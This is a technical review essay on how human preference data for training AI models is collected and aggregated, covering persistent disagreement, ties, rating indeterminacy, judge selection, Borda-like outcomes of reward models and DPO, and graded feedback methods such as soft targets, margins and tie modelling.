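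Measuring τ for a single comparison takes many people. If 64 people each answer an evenly split comparison twice and τ is small, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.125. Estimating the average τ over many comparisons takes only three answers to each, two from one annotator and one from another. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of that average is about 0.04, provided that different people answer each comparison. An analyst would then know how much of the disagreement in the data set is persistent, but not which comparisons it concerns.

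### Letting people decline to choose

If annotators may decline to choose, α is the share who decline, and μ is the share who pick the first reply minus the share who pick the second. These shares don't determine τ. Suppose 40 percent pick the first reply, 40 percent pick the second and 20 percent decline. If these are three groups with fixed views, τ is 0.8, but if every annotator is choosing at random with those probabilities, τ is 0. To learn all three quantities, the analyst needs to ask the same annotators the question repeatedly and let them decline.

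Saravanan and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with three kinds of comparison. One had little persistent disagreement and few people without a preference, one had high τ (0.35), and one had high α (0.35). The task was to decide whether to treat the disagreement as noise, personalise the response, or ask for more information. With 512 forced choices per comparison, accuracy was little better than chance. Adding repeated questions made it possible to identify the comparisons with high τ, and adding an option to decline made it possible to identify those with high α. Making all three decisions reliably required both. But the simulated annotators followed the model exactly, so the test can't show whether real people do.

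Annotators who are forced to choose may not break ties at random. If everyone considers two replies equal but 70 percent pick the longer one, the vote is 70 to 30 although μ is 0. Showing the replies in random order cancels out a habit of picking whichever comes first, but not a habit of picking the longer one. If each person always breaks ties the same way, these habits will look like persistent disagreement when questions are repeated.

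Even a correct τ does not show that people hold different values. Some annotators may always read "helpful" as "informative" and others as "supportive". They would disagree persistently, but clearer instructions might resolve the disagreement, and training a separate model for each group would be a mistake. α doesn't distinguish a tie from a refusal or from two replies that are good in ways that are hard to compare, unless annotators can choose a separate answer for each.

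### Marking every reasonable option

Annotators may also have to choose between answers that both seem right. Whether a joke is toxic can depend on who is telling it, and if the instructions don't cover this, the same annotator may consider both "yes" and "no" reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares questions that ask for one option with questions that ask for every option that could reasonably apply.

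Their model connects the two formats with two matrices:

forced choices = F × E × θ

Here θ lists the share of people who would, after careful thought, consider each set of options reasonable. For a yes/no question, the sets are only "yes", only "no", and both. The error matrix E gives the probability that someone with one set in mind reports another, for instance because they overlooked an option. If a quarter of those who would accept both answers miss "yes", E moves a quarter of them to only "no". The forced-choice matrix F gives the probability of picking each option from a reported set. If people who accept both answers pick either one equally often, F is

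| | Only "yes" is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Both are reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks "yes" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Picks "no" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Two populations with different views can then give identical forced choices, even if nobody makes an error.

| | Only "yes" | Only "no" | Both | Pick "yes" when forced | Consider "yes" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
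| Population 2 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

If the question is whether a reply is toxic, a moderator who removes any reply that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic should remove it for population 2 but not for population 1. The moderator can't tell from forced choices which population is answering.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that, when annotators make no errors, forced choices identify θ only if the question has a separate answer for every set of options an annotator might consider reasonable. For a yes/no question, it is enough to add "maybe" and tell annotators to pick it when both answers are reasonable. Three options can form seven non-empty sets, so questions with more options would need many extra answers. Asking annotators to mark every reasonable option is simpler.

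### Choosing an automated judge

Developers increasingly use language models to rate the outputs of other AI systems, and they often select the model whose ratings agree best with people's. Forcing annotators to choose a single answer can lead developers to select the wrong model. This example is adapted from Guerdan and colleagues.

| | Only "yes" | Only "no" | Both | Answer picked if both are reasonable | "Yes" when forced |
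|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 10% | "no" | 40% |
| Judge Z | 0% | 60% | 40% | "yes" | 40% |
| Judge W | 40% | 50% | 10% | "yes" | 50% |

Judge Z matches people's forced choices perfectly, but it always considers "no" reasonable, while only 60 percent of people do. Judge W considers the same sets of answers reasonable as people do. It looks worse because it picks "yes" when both answers are reasonable, while people pick "no".

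Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual accuracy. They measured how well the judges decided which outputs to filter and estimated how common a property is. In the largest gap they report, judges selected by their agreement with forced choices performed 31 percent worse than judges selected by comparing sets of reasonable options.

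The human side of this comparison was partly simulated. The data sets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume a probability, β, that someone who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of values taken from the language models, which had answered in both formats. When the models judged whether summaries were fluent, β ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53, so two models can make the same forced choices and still differ widely in which answers they would accept.

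Developers who already have forced choices can estimate β by asking some annotators the same questions in both formats. On a yes/no question,

share who consider "yes" reasonable = share who pick "yes" + β × share who pick "no"

In population 2, a third of those who pick "no" also accept "yes", which gives 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 0.6, the correct share. In the experiments, 100 pairs of answers were enough to select judges almost as well as if β were known exactly. But the method uses one β for a whole task, although people who call a reply harmless are probably more willing to accept "harmful" for a borderline reply than for a clearly harmless one.

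If developers have only forced-choice answers, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the judge's distribution of answers with people's, instead of comparing majority labels. Choosing judges by one such measure worked nearly as well as their own method until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

### Why people disagree about AI responses

Real preference data seem to contain all of these situations. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Saravanan and colleagues cite, found that disagreement often came from underspecified tasks, differences in response style, or refusals, not just from annotators' mistakes.

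These causes don't correspond neatly to the three quantities. If a user asks for "a poem about the sea" and the replies are a haiku and a long ballad, an annotator who always prefers short poems adds to persistent disagreement. An annotator who is unsure what the user wanted may choose differently next time, which looks like noise. If both replies refuse a request in nearly the same words, most annotators may have no preference. So a developer can't infer τ or α just from knowing that a prompt was underspecified or that a reply was a refusal.

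Padmakumar and colleagues sorted 150 pairs of responses from six data sets by two possible causes of disagreement. Three annotators judged that about 70 percent of the prompts had several correct answers, and that in 26 pairs the two responses paraphrased each other. The annotators also estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. A reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.57 when several answers were correct and at 0.80 when only one was. Whether the responses were paraphrases made almost no difference to the correlation (0.63 against 0.64).

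This test is small, and it used annotators' guesses about what other people would prefer instead of a survey of those people. The correlations also ranged from 0.25 to 0.97 across data sets, so the kind of prompt may not explain the whole gap. Asking for predictions lets a few annotators express how divided they expect people to be, but someone who predicts a five-to-five split could still mean two camps, a tie or general uncertainty.

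### Answers without a stable view

People sometimes answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random between surveys. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the human feedback used to train AI systems also contains non-attitudes. They distinguish these from preferences that people construct on the spot, which depend on whatever the question brings to mind.

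The evidence comes from ratings between 0 and 100 in two data sets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Two ratings by the same person of similar prompts, or of similar prompts with their responses, counted as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20 percent of the pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms 36 percent were. Some of these differences may be justified, because the prompts were similar but not always equivalent.

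A stricter comparison used three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that the researchers considered to mean the same thing. In 16.7 percent of cases, one person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave the maximum harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. In PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

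Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator rated the same prompt and response more than once and the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They called 25 of these cases (57 percent) non-attitudes and 14 constructed preferences. The 57 percent describes only these inconsistent cases, not all ratings. The researchers chose between the two categories depending on whether they thought the content gave people any basis for a preference, so their finding that inconsistent ratings of generic content were all non-attitudes is partly true by definition.

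In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. If inconsistency were only random noise around a shared view, the two halves should have had similar averages. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts.

The new verdicts are not necessarily better. Someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 looks consistent because ratings in that range can't differ by 15 points, which may explain part of the link between consistency and high ratings. Removing any group of annotators would also change the outcome of some close votes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve reward models.

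Forced choices may be more stable than these ratings, because an annotator can waver between 60 and 80 for one reply while always preferring it to another. But forcing a choice also makes instability harder to see. Three ratings of 10, 50 and 100 look suspicious, but someone with no view on which of two greetings is better still has to pick one, and the vote doesn't show that they had no view. If such people choose at random, their votes pull the result towards an even split.

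### The case for forced choice

Forced choice is quick, and annotators don't have to learn when two replies are close enough to count as a tie. Marking every reasonable option may take longer when there are many options. But Guerdan and colleagues point out that it could be easier on a yes/no question, because annotators don't have to choose between two acceptable answers.

Forced choice also prevents evasive ties, which annotators might give to avoid thinking hard or taking a position. Suppose 100 annotators would each pick the better reply 60 percent of the time if they had to choose. If 80 of them call it a tie instead, only 20 votes remain, perhaps 12 to 8. The standard error of the 60 percent share rises from about 5 to 11 percentage points, and the developer would need five times as many annotators to restore the original precision.

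This advantage exists only if having to choose makes people look harder or reveal a slight preference. Someone who would otherwise click "tie" without reading may click a reply at random, which provides no more information. When people really do consider the replies equal, forcing them to choose adds noise. Suppose 35 percent of people prefer the first reply, 15 percent prefer the second and 50 percent consider them equal. Making everyone choose roughly doubles the number of annotators needed to estimate μ with the same precision, because half the votes are random.

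Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the distribution of answers. This could mean that people had been inventing opinions when they were forced to choose, or that they picked "I don't know" because it was easier than deciding on an answer.

A developer can investigate whether ties are genuine by randomly giving some annotators a forced choice and others the same comparison with a tie option. If the ties are genuine and people break them evenly when forced, both groups should give the same μ. In the example with 80 evasive ties, the forced choices would give 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, but the answers with a tie option would give 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04. A gap like this could also come from a habit such as picking the longer reply, so the developer should check whether it persists among replies of equal length.

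## What do pairwise comparisons leave unknown about a population's preferences?

Suppose a developer must choose between two answers for a chatbot that serves everybody. Sixty percent of users prefer answer A, and each gains 1 unit of benefit from getting A instead of B. The other 40 percent prefer B, and each gains 5 units from getting B instead of A. A wins the comparison with 60 percent of the votes, but choosing A gives an average benefit of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units, while choosing B gives 0.4 × 5 = 2 units.

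If A's supporters gained 5 units and B's gained 1, the votes would be the same and A would be the better choice. Polling more voters would not show which case is real.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which spares the majority a small inconvenience but greatly harms some low-income users. The paper also proves that, even with unlimited data, no fixed method can always use anonymous comparisons to rank responses by their average benefit.

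Their proof assumes that people always pick the response they prefer. Real people are inconsistent, but they make fewer slips when they care more, so their choices reveal something about the strength of their preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who gains 1 unit from A picks it 73 percent of the time, and someone who gains 5 units from B picks it 99 percent of the time. A then gets 44 percent of the votes, and B wins. If people were more consistent, as though the gains were 2 and 10, A would get 53 percent and win. The winner therefore depends on how noisy the voters are, even when the relative benefits stay the same. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the impossibility result to every continuous relation between strength of preference and choice.

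### Trade-offs between prompts

The strength of preferences matters even when only one person's preferences count. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method that uses only comparisons of responses can always find the model that the developer most prefers.

Two models and two prompts are enough to prove this. Suppose model 1 gives the right dose of a drug where model 2 gives a dangerous one, and model 2 writes the better birthday poem. Two developers agree about which reply is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the dose and the other, who runs a poetry app, cares more about the poem. Their comparisons are identical, so any method that relies only on these comparisons must choose the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them.

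Such trade-offs are common in training. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples during a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Average performance improved, but performance on 27 percent of the examples was worse at the end than at the start.

The share of people who prefer one reply to another is a poor measure of how strongly they prefer it. Nearly everyone would prefer a reply after either an obvious spelling mistake was fixed or dangerous medical advice was removed, so a Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large.

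### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements. The annotators reported that naming an amount took 6 to 10 percent longer than only choosing the better response. The amount was high, for example, for replacing the error message "#NAME?" with a proper answer about data structures, and low for replacing one acceptable explanation of the term "nuclear family" with another.

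Instead of predicting who wins, their training method makes the difference between two responses' scores match the stated amount w, by minimizing

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

The table compares it with ordinary DPO.

| Test | DPO | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the model the annotator prefers | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Favours the response people prefer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
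| The same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first row tests the theorem most directly. Its two models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which model they preferred overall. The methods chose differently in 48 of 401 cases. The method trained on amounts was right in 92 percent of those cases, and DPO in 33 percent.

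The other rows come from training a full chatbot and are weaker evidence. Both methods favoured the response people preferred only about half the time, and weighting the test by stated amounts helps the method trained on such amounts. In a simulation, the new method achieved a 50 percent higher average reward than DPO, but it received exact differences in reward, which human annotators cannot supply.

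Annotators did not have to pay the amounts they stated, so they could exaggerate freely. The amounts also depend on wealth, since a rich annotator may offer 20 dollars for an improvement that matters more to a poor annotator who offers 5. Whitfill and Slocum assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person regardless of how much money that person already has. They also divide each annotator's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, so someone who offers 1 and 3 dollars for two improvements counts the same as someone who offers 10 and 30.

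This rescaling removes the effect of wealth on the overall size of the amounts, but also any real difference in how much the two people care. It preserves what matters most to each person, which is enough for a theorem about one developer but does not settle how to weigh people against each other. If the analyst rescaled every user's gain in the opening example to 1, A would win again.

Comparing benefits between people requires an assumption about their units, because multiplying all of one person's benefits by ten, including the benefit of money, would change neither their choices nor the amounts they would pay. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If one user in a hundred claimed to gain 1,000 units from a response, that claimed gain would outweigh a loss of 10 units for each of the other 99.

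Response times may also measure the strength of a preference, without annotators having to state it. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use a model from psychology in which evidence for the two options accumulates at random until it reaches a boundary. A stronger preference makes the evidence drift faster, so people tend to answer sooner. If the choice probabilities are those of the Bradley-Terry model, B's supporters in the opening example answer about 2.3 times as fast as A's. Echenique and colleagues prove that times and choices together determine the average strength of preference, even if each anonymous person answers only once.

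The proof requires everyone to have the same boundary, meaning that they all want equally strong evidence before answering. Otherwise, someone who answers quickly because they want less evidence would seem to have a strong preference. The method worked on simulated data and on data from an experiment in which people chose between earlier and later payments. Standard data sets of chatbot comparisons don't record response times, and long replies would add reading time unrelated to preference.

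### Hidden types and questions about three responses

Pairwise comparisons can also hide which preferences occur together in the same person. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses in the order A-B-C and the other half ranks them C-B-A. In a second population, all six possible orders are equally common. Both populations split evenly on every pair, so these proportions can't distinguish them.

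| Question | Half A-B-C, half C-B-A | All six orders |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| A or C? | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| B or C? | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Which of the three is best? | A 50%, B 0%, C 50% | 33% each |

The difference matters to a developer who wants to avoid giving anyone their least favourite response. In the first population nobody ranks B last, while in the second a third of people do.

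Combining both kinds of question reveals how common each order is. People who prefer A to B have the order A-B-C, A-C-B or C-A-B, and those with the first two orders also call A the best of the three. So

share with order C-A-B = share who prefer A to B − share who call A the best

This is 50 − 50 = 0 percent in the first population and 50 − 33 = 17 percent in the second. The same subtraction works for the other five orders.

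With four responses, questions about three are no longer enough on their own to determine how many people hold each ranking. Suppose half of one population has the order A-B-C-D and half has B-A-D-C, while another population is divided equally between A-B-D-C and B-A-C-D. If each person answers one question about two or three of the responses, even by ranking all three, both populations give the same answers in the same proportions. The populations differ only in whether those who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

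A general result therefore needs further assumptions. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that each response has known features ψ, such as its length and politeness, and that each person has a hidden set of weights β for them. Each person answers one question anonymously. If half of the population has weights β and the other half has −β, every comparison of two responses splits 50/50 whatever β is, so comparisons cannot identify how the weights are distributed.

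Choices among three or more responses can, by a theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics. Its conditions are:

- A person's reward for a response is β·ψ, and the chance of choosing a response is proportional to e^(β·ψ).
- If m_l is the average of the l-th power of the length of β, every m_l is finite and the sum of m_l^(−1/l) over all l is infinite. This rules out distributions with very heavy tails. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions satisfy it.
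- The features of each response can take every value in some region around zero.
- People's weights are independent of the features of the responses they see.
- Each question offers at least three responses.

"Ternary" in the paper's subtitle means that annotators compare three responses, though they need only pick the best. A comparison of two responses with a tie option would not qualify. The third condition fails if, for instance, longer responses are always more polite, because one then cannot tell from the data whether people value length or politeness. The fourth fails if a chatbot has already learned to give long answers to people who like them.

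For a simple case, suppose length is the only feature, with values of −1, 0 and 1 for short, medium and long. In one population half of the people have a weight of 1 and half have −1, and in another the weights are 3 and −3. Comparisons split evenly in both. When people choose among all three, the medium response gets

1 / (1 + e^β + e^(−β))

of the votes, which is 24 percent in the first population and 5 percent in the second.

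The three-way question thus seems to measure strength of preference, but only because people with weak preferences make more mistakes. If everybody always chose their favourite, the medium response would get no votes in either population. Rankings have the same limit, since making all of someone's preferences five times as strong doesn't change how they rank the responses. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) also studies the limits of rankings of more than two responses.

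Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way questions on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user answered one question. The method alternates between estimating each user's type and training a model for each type, much as the Dawid-Skene algorithm alternates between estimating true answers and confusion matrices. For the two opposites, the best of the resulting models predicted preferences with 58 percent accuracy after three-way questions, against 52 and 55 percent after pairwise comparisons. For the third personality, accuracy was slightly lower after three-way questions, at 63 percent against 65. When the personalities were known in training, the models reached 71 to 77 percent. The gains are modest, and some may come from the extra information in a choice among three options rather than from identifiability.

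### What pooled comparisons recover

When developers pool anonymous comparisons, the data still determine the share of people who preferred each response, for each prompt and each pair of responses that people compared. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) calls these shares the conditional preference distribution.

A reward model with one score per response can reproduce these shares only if the odds multiply. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, A must beat C by 4 to 1. Suppose three equal groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. Standard training would give all three responses the same score, so the model would predict an even split for every pair.

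Training generally finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predictions are closest to the observed shares, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues with 131,072 comparisons, predicted shares were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when a Bradley-Terry model could fit the true shares and 6.6 points when none could. They show that such a model always fits if the preferred and rejected responses are statistically independent for a given prompt. This condition is likely to fail when someone wrote each preferred response by editing the rejected one.

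Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and all pairs equally common, the resulting scores rank responses as the Borda voting rule does, by each response's average chance of beating another response. If 60 percent of people have the order A-B-C and 40 percent have B-C-A, B ranks first with an average of 0.7, compared with 0.6 for A, even though 60 percent of people prefer A to B.

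| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most people prefer A to B. This is because the Borda count uses the number of ranks between two responses as a rough measure of how strongly people prefer one to the other, and B's supporters place it two ranks above A, while A's supporters place A only one rank above B. But the number of ranks between A and B depends on which other responses are in the data. With a different third response, A's supporters might rank them A-C-B and B's supporters B-A-C. A would then average 80 percent and B 40 percent, even if nobody's feelings about A and B had changed.

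Voters can also gain under this rule by lying about their preferences. In the table's example, if A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 percent and C's would rise to 50, leaving A in first place with 60.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores do rank responses by average benefit when people's departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each, apart from some unusual distributions. Individual quirks would meet this condition, but the Pell Grant example does not, because low-income students all depart from the average in the same direction on the same response.

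Shirali and colleagues show that DPO follows the Borda order too, and that the order depends on how developers sample responses. In one of their examples, two equally large groups judge three responses:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's reward | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2's reward | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

DPO's preferred response changes from response 2 to response 1 when response 3's share of the sampled responses rises from 2 to 4 percent. Unlimited data would not remove this effect.

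Another of their examples shows how mediocre responses can win. One third of people strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Short and long summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, while medium ones have an average of 1. Medium summaries still come first, winning 50.3 percent of their comparisons.

Shirali and colleagues also examined 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how strongly different political groups favoured each answer and found that changing the sampling could alter the Borda order for 306 questions, or 20 percent. The top answer could change for 136. But they inferred these strengths from how often each group gave each answer, so the results depend on the same kind of choice model that makes strength hard to verify.

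The worst case is much worse than these examples. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) divide the highest possible average benefit by the average benefit a training method achieves. Their results depend on β, which describes how sharply strength of preference determines choice. For standard training, the worst-case ratio is at least about β when β is large. If training also penalises straying from the original model, the ratio can grow exponentially with β or have no limit. Nash learning looks for a model that no other model beats in more than half of comparisons. Its worst-case ratio is about β/2, the lowest any method can guarantee. These figures are for the least favourable populations, so they don't predict the loss for a typical one.

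### What annotator identifiers add

An identifier shows which answers came from the same person. In the example with four responses, it would be enough to ask each person to compare A with B and C with D, then check which choices occur together.

Two answers from the same person also help to correct estimates of average strength. Suppose half of a population is indifferent between two responses and the other half prefers the first by 2 units. The average is 1 unit. The first response gets 69 percent of the votes, which a model with a single score would read as a difference of only 0.8 units. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to estimate how much the strength varies between people, and then correct for it with

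share of votes ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) × V

where m is the average difference, V its variance and σ the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. For m = 1 and V = 1, this gives 68.6 percent, close to the true share. The approximation breaks down when people differ greatly. In the opening example it predicts that A gets 61 percent of the votes, instead of the 44 percent that the Bradley-Terry model implies.

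An exact method exists if a representative of every type answers every comparison. It uses only unanimous votes. Multiplying the odds for each representative gives

P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = e^(sum of everyone's differences)

so unanimous votes reveal the total strength, and hence the average. For the opening example, take three people who gain 1 unit from A and two who gain 5 from B. The sum is 3 − 10 = −7, so unanimous votes favour B by about 1,100 to 1. But the five agree on only 1.9 percent of occasions, and the method discards all the other votes. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every consistent method of this direct kind has to discard the votes that are not unanimous. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores avoids the waste, but requires enough data on every type.

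Identifiers also let a developer give some people's preferences more weight than others'. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), training can reach any weighted average of people's preferences if the developer can weight each person's labels separately for each comparison. With anonymous labels, it can reach at most one result, whichever comparisons the developer collects. To reproduce the true average difference in the opening example, A's supporters would need 26 percent of the weight instead of 60. To calculate that figure, the developer must know how strong each side's preferences are, which identifiers alone do not show.

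Repeated answers can reveal it under the Bradley-Terry model. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how often each person must repeat a comparison before the analyst can rank chatbots by average benefit. One of their methods gives each person a score of

H(votes for A) − H(votes for B), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0

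and averages the scores. Someone who chooses A eight times out of eight scores 2.72, and someone who chooses it six times scores 0.95. In the version of the opening example with gains of 2 and 10, the expected average wrongly favours A with up to seven votes per person and favours B from the eighth. The number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average benefit between two chatbots, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate.

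All of these calculations treat consistency as a sign of strong preferences. Annotators who read carefully, or who remember and repeat their earlier answers, will contradict themselves less often and so appear to care more. Few existing data sets have enough repeated comparisons to try the method. In January 2024 the chatbot comparison site LM Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per person.

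## Do finer-grained answers train better AI models?

Repeating comparisons can show how strongly people prefer one reply to another, but it is expensive. It is cheaper to ask each annotator how much better the preferred reply is. Many developers already ask this but discard much of the answer before training.

### What developers ask and what they keep

Kagrecha and colleagues describe how several projects used human feedback. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a scale from −4 to 4 without a 0, so annotators could express four strengths of preference for either reply but could not declare a tie. OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries and Meta's reports on its language models Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024) describe scales with several strengths on each side and a neutral midpoint.

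Most of these developers reduced the answers to two or three levels to train their reward models. Llama 2 was an exception, because Meta also used the stated strength of each preference as a margin (explained below). One common method counts an answer as a vote only if its size, ignoring the sign, exceeds a threshold. Suppose five annotators answer 1, 1, 1, −4 and −4, where positive numbers favour the first reply. With a threshold of 0, the first reply wins by three votes to two. With a threshold of 1, only the two −4 answers count, so the second reply wins. Another method keeps neutral answers and counts each as half a vote for each reply.

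Some newer public data sets, such as HelpSteer3 (2025), also record strength of preference, but standard DPO uses only which reply won.

### Soft targets

Let Δ be the score of the preferred reply minus the score of the other. Standard training minimizes −ln σ(Δ), where σ is the logistic function. This loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so a single comparison always pushes the two scores further apart. A soft target replaces the all-or-nothing label with a number z between 0 and 1:

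loss = −z ln σ(Δ) − (1 − z) ln σ(−Δ)

This loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = z. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2025) suggests, for example, treating "slightly better" as a 60 percent preference (z = 0.6). The loss is then lowest when the scores differ by 0.41, and training pulls them closer together if they differ by more.

The method assumes "marginal unbiasedness", meaning that for any pair of replies, the graded answers average to the population's probability of preferring the first reply. Using ordinary votes, coded as 1 and 0, already requires a version of this assumption. If graded answers satisfy it too, they are less noisy, because answers between 0 and 1 with an average of p have a variance of at most p(1 − p), and only answers of exactly 0 or 1 reach that maximum.

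Suppose half of the annotators would give a reply 80 percent and the other half 40 percent, for an average of 60. The graded answers have a variance of 0.04. Votes have a higher variance, 0.24, because each vote is in effect a graded answer followed by a biased coin toss. A developer would therefore need six times as many votes as graded answers to estimate the average equally well.

The paper also proves that finer feedback lowers Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random noise. This tightens the limit on how much worse a reward model can do on new data than on its training data. In the paper's experiments, finer feedback improved reward models on data both like and unlike the training data. Adding a certain proportion of ties also helped.

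The paper supports its assumption by appealing to the wisdom of crowds, as in Galton's ox-weighing contest. But the ox had a measurable weight, while the developer chooses what percentage "slightly better" stands for. Real annotators also may not choose at random. If all of them find one reply slightly better, it may win 100 percent of the votes while the soft target is 60 percent, and the population preference can't equal both.

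A developer could check the percentages by having one group grade some pairs of replies and another group only choose between them. For each pair, the first group's average grade should match how the second group's choices split. If it doesn't, the developer has to decide whether the reward model should learn how many people prefer a reply or how much better they find it.

### Margins

Training can also use the stated strength of a preference as a margin m, as it did for Llama 2. The loss becomes −ln σ(Δ − m), so the preferred reply's lead Δ must be larger before the loss is small. At a lead of 2 points, the gradient that widens the lead has size 0.12 without a margin, 0.27 with a margin of 1 and 0.73 with a margin of 3. Even a slight preference still widens this lead, whereas a soft target of 60 percent would narrow it.

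Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested margins proportional to stated strength. They trained two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on HelpSteer3. They used a separate reward model to compare each trained model's replies to 800 prompts with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO. The table shows win rates in percent, so 50 means no improvement.

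| Training method | 1 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Margins based on strength | 50.6 | 54.8 |
| The same, adjusted for reply length | not reported | 56.6 |
| The same, with a learned scale for each prompt | 61.5 | 65.3 |
| SimPO, which adjusts for length but ignores strength | 51.2 | 58.9 |

Margins alone made no clear difference to the smaller model and helped the larger one a little. Most of the full method's gain came from its other parts, and SimPO, which doesn't use strength, did better than margins alone. The researchers trained each model with a single random seed, so the figures do not show how much the results vary between training runs.

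The learned scale q allows choices to be noisier on some prompts than others. Choices between replies determine only the ratio Δ/q, but known margins can separate Δ from q. If the same replies appear with margins of 1 and 3, the values of (Δ − m)/q differ by 2/q, so q can be calculated from the difference. However, annotators' answers don't supply these values, and most prompts in the data have only one pair of replies. Khorasani and colleagues therefore predict q from features of the prompt, and do not claim that it measures the annotators' noise.

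### Ties

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, extend the Bradley-Terry model to ties:

P(first preferred) = σ(Δ − α)

P(second preferred) = σ(−Δ − α)

Here Δ is the first reply's score minus the second's, and a tie has the remaining probability. The constant α determines how common ties are. With the paper's value of 0.5, two replies with equal scores tie 24 percent of the time, and replies 2 points apart tie 11 percent of the time. A tie is therefore evidence that the scores are close, and training on it pulls them together. DPO doesn't model ties, so it has to discard them or treat one reply as the winner.

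They trained two models on 20,000 pairs of replies each, and counted a pair as a tie if GPT-4 had given both replies the same quality score. The table shows results on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10.

| Ties in the training data | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
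| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO beat DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, including the two where the training data had no ties, so part of its advantage comes from α acting as a margin. Replacing clear preferences with ties made Mistral worse, while Llama 3 did best with 20 percent ties.

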